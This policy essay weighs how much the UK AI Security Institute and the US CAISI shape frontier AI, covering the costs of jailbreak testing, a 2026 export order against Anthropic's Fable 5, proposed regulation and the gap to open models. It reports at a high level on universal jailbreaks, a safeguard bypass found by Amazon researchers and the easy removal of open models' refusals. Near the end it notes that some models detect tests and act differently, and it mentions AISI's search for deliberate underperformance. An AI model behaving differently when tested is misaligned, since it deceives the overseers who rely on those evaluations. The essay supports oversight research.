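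## Whether small public sums can shape frontier development

The AI Security Institute describes itself as working with developers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed". A public body could do this in four ways:

- A developer fixes a safeguard after the body's testers break it.
- A developer delays, limits or withdraws a model.
- Ministers or legislators base a rule on the body's evidence.
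- Public money pays for a model that competes with the companies' own.

Fixing a safeguard may take a few skilled testers and a cooperative company. Building a competing model takes far more money, and delaying a release may depend on legal power rather than money.

Influence also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a company's own staff would have found the same flaw a week later, the public tester made little difference. Nobody can observe how the years since 2023 would have gone without AISI or CAISI, so the best available comparison is with what companies, non-profits and universities did on the same subjects.

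### Too little money to keep pace

Neil Lawrence told the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that the taskforce's £100 million was "not a lot of money" for the challenge of rethinking many institutions. He pointed out that UK Research and Innovation had about £7 billion a year. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, supported the government's ambition and did not criticise the sum. But she said that industrial laboratories' budgets for talent and compute meant the state could not "do what we have always done".

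The sum was small as a budget for building models. Ben Brooks told the same hearing that the government of Abu Dhabi had funded the most powerful open language model then available, so public money can produce a competitor. But Brooks compared its performance with that of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had already released GPT-4. A government that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to pay for a new model every generation.

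Testing costs much less. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer a wide range of requests its safeguards should block. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. With the overheads in the Institute for Progress's cost model, an employee who works 1,800 hours a year costs about $250 an hour, so seven hours cost less than $2,000. That excludes the time it took to build the team, but it is still a small sum for finding a serious weakness in a leading model.

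Testing safeguards costs more as they improve. Anthropic's staff, AISI, the US government and private organisations attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" before its release in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. If the total was 3,000 hours, the work cost about $760,000 at roughly $253 an hour. Testing 12 such models a year would cost about $9 million, nearly all of CAISI's $10 million. A public body with that budget could pay for a share of this work but could not replace the companies' own testing.

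A public body can also give its results and tools away. Governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025). A small institute such as Canada's could use Inspect instead of paying engineers to write its own software.

Beaumont calls Inspect and its companion programs the most widely used "government-backed" evaluation tools, which is a narrow category. Non-profits also share their methods, and AISI used one from METR to measure the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Similar free software would probably exist without AISI, but perhaps later and with less money for maintenance.

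AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. The Trends Report does not compare named models or developers, so a business could not use it to choose the model with the best safeguards.

### What developers fixed after AISI's tests

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024.

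The clearest evidence of influence comes from AISI's work on biological misuse. Beaumont wrote that joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and that the institute's work with developers had led to "concrete mitigations". He did not say how many of the flaws the companies fixed, or whether their own testers already knew about some of them.

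The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is weaker evidence than it looks. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* mentions better safeguards alongside AISI's work to strengthen them. But AISI attributed the improvement to extra layers of protection at several companies, and found that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort and money the developer spent on them. The comparison also covers only two models and one subject, biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere.

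Even if AISI had never existed, the companies would have wanted to stop people from using their products to make weapons. They have their own testers and hire private ones. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards after AISI and the US government had both tested them. AISI most likely contributed by getting developers to fix some flaws sooner, particularly in biology, where government specialists have knowledge that private testers lack.

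There is less evidence that AISI has delayed a release. Beaumont's list of ten achievements for 2025 does not include a delay. A developer might have privately postponed a launch to fix a flaw that AISI found, but outsiders could not know.

### Evidence for lawmakers

AISI's Trends Report gave ministers measurements of how quickly the risks were growing. In early 2024, models completed about 10% of cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and by late 2025 they completed half. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% to 60% in two years. AISI stressed that these tests were simplified and that models would probably fail to copy themselves in real conditions.

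METR and others were measuring similar trends, so lawmakers could have learned without AISI that capabilities were rising fast. Some of AISI's other studies would have been harder to replace. In one, people without a scientific background tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of producing workable instructions than those who used only the internet. Few private organisations could run such a study safely and pass the sensitive details to government.

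AISI also tested AI persuasion on more than 76,000 people. It found that techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. A company that sells these models has little reason to pay for such a study and publish the result. A university might have done so but would have needed a large grant.

AISI has influenced what ministers say about AI more clearly than it has influenced legislation. Prime Minister Burnham drew on AISI's advice when he warned about loss of control in November 2026, but he was still asking companies for voluntary transparency.

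### What a legal order achieved in 18 days

DSIT gave AISI no say over model releases when it founded the institute, so a larger budget would not let AISI stop one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a study of six ways of governing AI, includes among its criteria for legitimate oversight an outside authority that can correct or halt a system and a body that can impose consequences for poor performance. An institute that can only advise meets neither condition by itself.

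In June 2026 the US Commerce Department showed how much legal power can do without a large budget. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including its own staff in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

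The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocked more harmless requests.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, technical staff to work alongside official testers, and "a significant compute allocation". Some of this built on existing cooperation. On 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

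Within 18 days, the letter led to a withdrawn release, a new safeguard and in-kind contributions. AISI's three years of voluntary testing have produced no comparable result.

### Why power still needs expert staff

A government that can withdraw a model also has to judge which models are dangerous enough to withdraw. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code.

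If that is right, the order removed a product used by a great many people without removing the danger, because they could do the same things with other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, which makes the government's case difficult to assess.

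This was a question for CAISI, which belongs to the same department that issued the order. It is unclear whether officials asked the centre to check the Amazon report before Lutnick signed the letter. CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The results may have helped persuade the government to lift the controls. But official testers had also examined the safeguards before launch, and their work did not prevent the order. Their findings may not have reached the people who made the decision, or may not have persuaded them.

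The legal basis was uncertain too. Mayer Brown found no precedent for treating an AI model itself as a controlled export. The department had also said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the administration.

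Rost's comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration supports the case for both power and expertise. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, and it can order recalls. Rost rates its accountability as strong, partly because its reviewers can still assess the narrow systems in these devices.

Frontier models are harder to assess, and Rost notes that recent ones can detect a test and change their behaviour. AISI searched more than 2,700 of its test records for deliberate underperformance. It found no explicit reasoning about underperforming on purpose, but a few models detected the test and acted differently. Better methods for detecting such behaviour would help a regulator as much as an advisory institute, so research funding remains useful if the law changes. Rost's ratings are one person's judgments of six cases, and Rost does not claim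 they prove what causes oversight to fail.

### The bills for a federal regulator

Anthropic objected to the June order but still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for such a system, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, but none had become law.

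The bills would need staff for different reasons:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Too few reviewers would mean delays for safe models as well as dangerous ones.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The number of staff would depend on how many companies it covered and how closely the evaluators watched each one.
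- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would need enough expertise to justify each decision to block a model.

A new regulator could not quickly hire all these people. CAISI already has testers and relationships with developers, so building it up now would be useful preparation even if Congress takes years to agree on a law. The EU did the reverse, giving its AI Office enforcement powers when the office's evaluation team had only 36 people.

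For now the American system is mostly voluntary and partly secret. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents about it to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the two had reached after a lawsuit. Without those documents, outsiders cannot tell how much official tests affect a release.

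### Brooks's case for open models

Ben Brooks welcomed the taskforce in 2023 but thought Britain was focusing too much on the frontier. He told the Lords that most uses of AI would need small models that organisations could adapt and run themselves, rather than the largest models from a few companies around San Francisco. With open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, a hospital could inspect the system and keep its data in-house. Brooks wanted steady public investment in this wider field, citing France, which had directed €40 million to open-source development and €500 million to language models more broadly.

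Brooks's employer, Stability AI, released open models and stood to gain from such a policy. But his argument has held up fairly well. Open models have stayed within months of the frontier, and Britain later put up to £500 million into its Sovereign AI Unit, many times what it spends on AISI each year. If the aim is to create an alternative to the largest companies, funding models and computers is more direct than funding tests.

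Ian Hogarth replied that a closed system gives governments something closer to an off switch, and that criminals had already adapted open image models to produce child sexual abuse material. He also argued that companies release open models for business reasons rather than from generosity. AISI has since found that people can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals and disable its other protections. The developer cannot repair a copy that someone has already downloaded, so an order like the one against Anthropic would come too late once an open model was public.

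Brooks and Hogarth disagreed mainly about how to divide public money. Brooks still expected developers of the most powerful models to go through rigorous evaluations before release, because those models might have dangerous abilities nobody had foreseen.

Open models also make a public tester more useful in one respect, because AISI and CAISI can test them without the developer's permission. The institutes can then warn users and governments, even if a Chinese developer ignores the results.

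### How far open models lag behind

Both institutes have measured the gap between open models and the leading closed ones. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, on benchmarks covering five fields and concluded in May that it was about eight months behind the frontier. In a later assessment, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was roughly level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cyber abilities of both Chinese models with those of closed ones.

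Private security firms also tested GLM-5.2. In June, Graphistry and Semgrep found that it performed about as well as leading American models on their cyber benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

| Evaluator | Open model | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months behind |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capabilities | Similar to a model from December 2025 |
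| AI Security Institute | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months behind |
| Graphistry and Semgrep, reported by Axios | GLM-5.2 | Investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities | On par with leading US models |

The results do not necessarily conflict, because the evaluators used different tests, but the differences matter for policy. If a closed model gains a dangerous cyber ability in January, an open model would have it between May and August by AISI's estimate, while an eight-month gap would give defenders until September. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025 and warned that defenders now had less time to prepare.

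Even without the public institutes, governments would have known that open models were close behind. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also describes a separate evaluation of GLM-5.2's safeguards. But officials who relied only on Graphistry and Semgrep might have concluded that the gap in cyber abilities had disappeared. The institutes added a comparison over time, from testers who do not sell AI models or security products.

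The effect on developers is probably small. Criticism from a foreign government gives DeepSeek and Z.ai little reason to change their models. Buyers may respond more, as Senator Budd argued about CAISI's earlier work on DeepSeek, but he gave no example of a business that had changed its plans.

This kind of influence requires publication. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a reported order in June to stop publishing. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contains a share valuation from 17 July, so the centre was still preparing at least one report more than five weeks after the order. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, whose weaknesses they had more reason to publicise.

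### Lawrence's warning about a central team

Lawrence's second criticism was of how the taskforce was organised. He used the term "absorptive capacity" for an organisation's ability to take in and use outside ideas. He described two ways of building it, drawing on his work at Amazon on machine learning for the supply chain.

A company can place specialists in the teams that have a problem to solve, or it can create a separate central group. Specialists within a team understand its problem, and the team feels it owns the solution. Lawrence thought a central group was better at absorbing deep technical knowledge quickly, but that it "really struggles" to pass it on to the rest of the organisation. In government, he wanted specialists to work closely with teams such as the call centres that deal with the public.

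He was also annoyed by the suggestion that government had almost no AI expertise, since he had advised it for seven years. Britain already had two £30 million research programmes on trustworthy and responsible AI, and he thought ministers were neglecting them in favour of a small new investment.

Lawrence supported the taskforce overall, and his own account contains the main argument for it. Experts in frontier AI were very hard to recruit, and spreading the first ten across government would have left each department with one person at most. A central team could at least test a model together. AISI has since tried to share its knowledge. Beaumont reported that in 2025 it ran exercises and briefings with national security partners and other parts of government. Inspect also makes AISI's methods available outside Whitehall. It is not known what departments did differently as a result.

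Lawrence also asked why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 moved the United States in a similar direction by assigning agencies such as the NSA to measure models' cyber abilities. These agencies can act on a warning more directly than a standards centre, but their process is classified, so outsiders learn less from the results.

### Would more money have prepared Washington for Mythos?

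The Institute for Progress argues that the federal government was "largely unprepared" when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in spring 2026, despite more than a year of warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks. It cites the hasty response by the White House and the financial authorities, and the uneven access to Mythos across agencies.

The uneven access is the strongest part of this evidence, because the agency that defends critical infrastructure was among those that had to wait for it. The hasty response is more ambiguous, since a government that reacts within days may have planned badly but is at least paying attention. Anthropic said it had worked with American officials on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years, so some parts of the government had relevant experience.

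More money would have helped with some parts of Washington's problem more than others. Officials did not need a larger CAISI to know that cyber abilities were rising, because AISI had reported publicly in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. But that forecast was too cautious, as AISI later found that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. More testers could have updated the forecast sooner and explained to each agency what it meant.

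Access to Mythos depended mainly on decisions by Anthropic and the government. A bigger CAISI could have tested the model in more depth and briefed the agencies that lacked access, but it could not have ordered Anthropic to give them access. Lawrence's warning applies well here, because knowledge in one part of the government did not automatically reach the part that needed it.

The administration's April 2026 request for $27 million was for the fiscal year starting in October, so it could not have paid for any preparation before Mythos. Even a large increase in the 2026 appropriation would have come too late for much hiring, because President Trump did not sign it until late January. Congress could have equipped CAISI by April 2026, but only by acting at least a year earlier and providing the money in fiscal 2025, when it left the institute's budget at $10 million.

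The centre lacked stable leadership as well as staff. In April the administration hired a CAISI director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next director resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was running the centre on an acting basis. An extra $74 million would have paid for many testers, but it would not have stopped the turnover of directors.

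By October the administration had also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that it planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. ABC News reported in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more attention and money. The move could give CAISI's advice more influence inside the government, but losing three senior people would weaken a team that already had too few.
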